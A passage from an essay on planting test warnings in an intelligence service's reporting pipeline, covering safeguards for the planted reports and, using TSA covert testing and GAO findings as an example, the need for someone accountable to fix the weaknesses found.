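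Planted reports should therefore carry a hidden label that blocks them from any system that can move forces. Someone outside the pipeline should keep a full list of them and be available at all hours to call off a test. The service also has to remove the reports afterwards, or they will distort its scores and its filters' training data.

Tests achieve little if nobody fixes the weaknesses they find. The US Transportation Security Administration sends undercover staff through airport checkpoints with forbidden items. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2008), found that the agency had no systematic process for considering the testers' recommendations or recording why it rejected them. By 2015 the agency had one, and its inspectors began submitting the weaknesses they found. According to Defense Daily, they submitted nine, and the agency had formally resolved none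 by September 2018. Whoever runs the tests in an intelligence service needs a named official with the money and authority to fix the filter, form or rule that stopped a warning, and a date for planting the same warning again.
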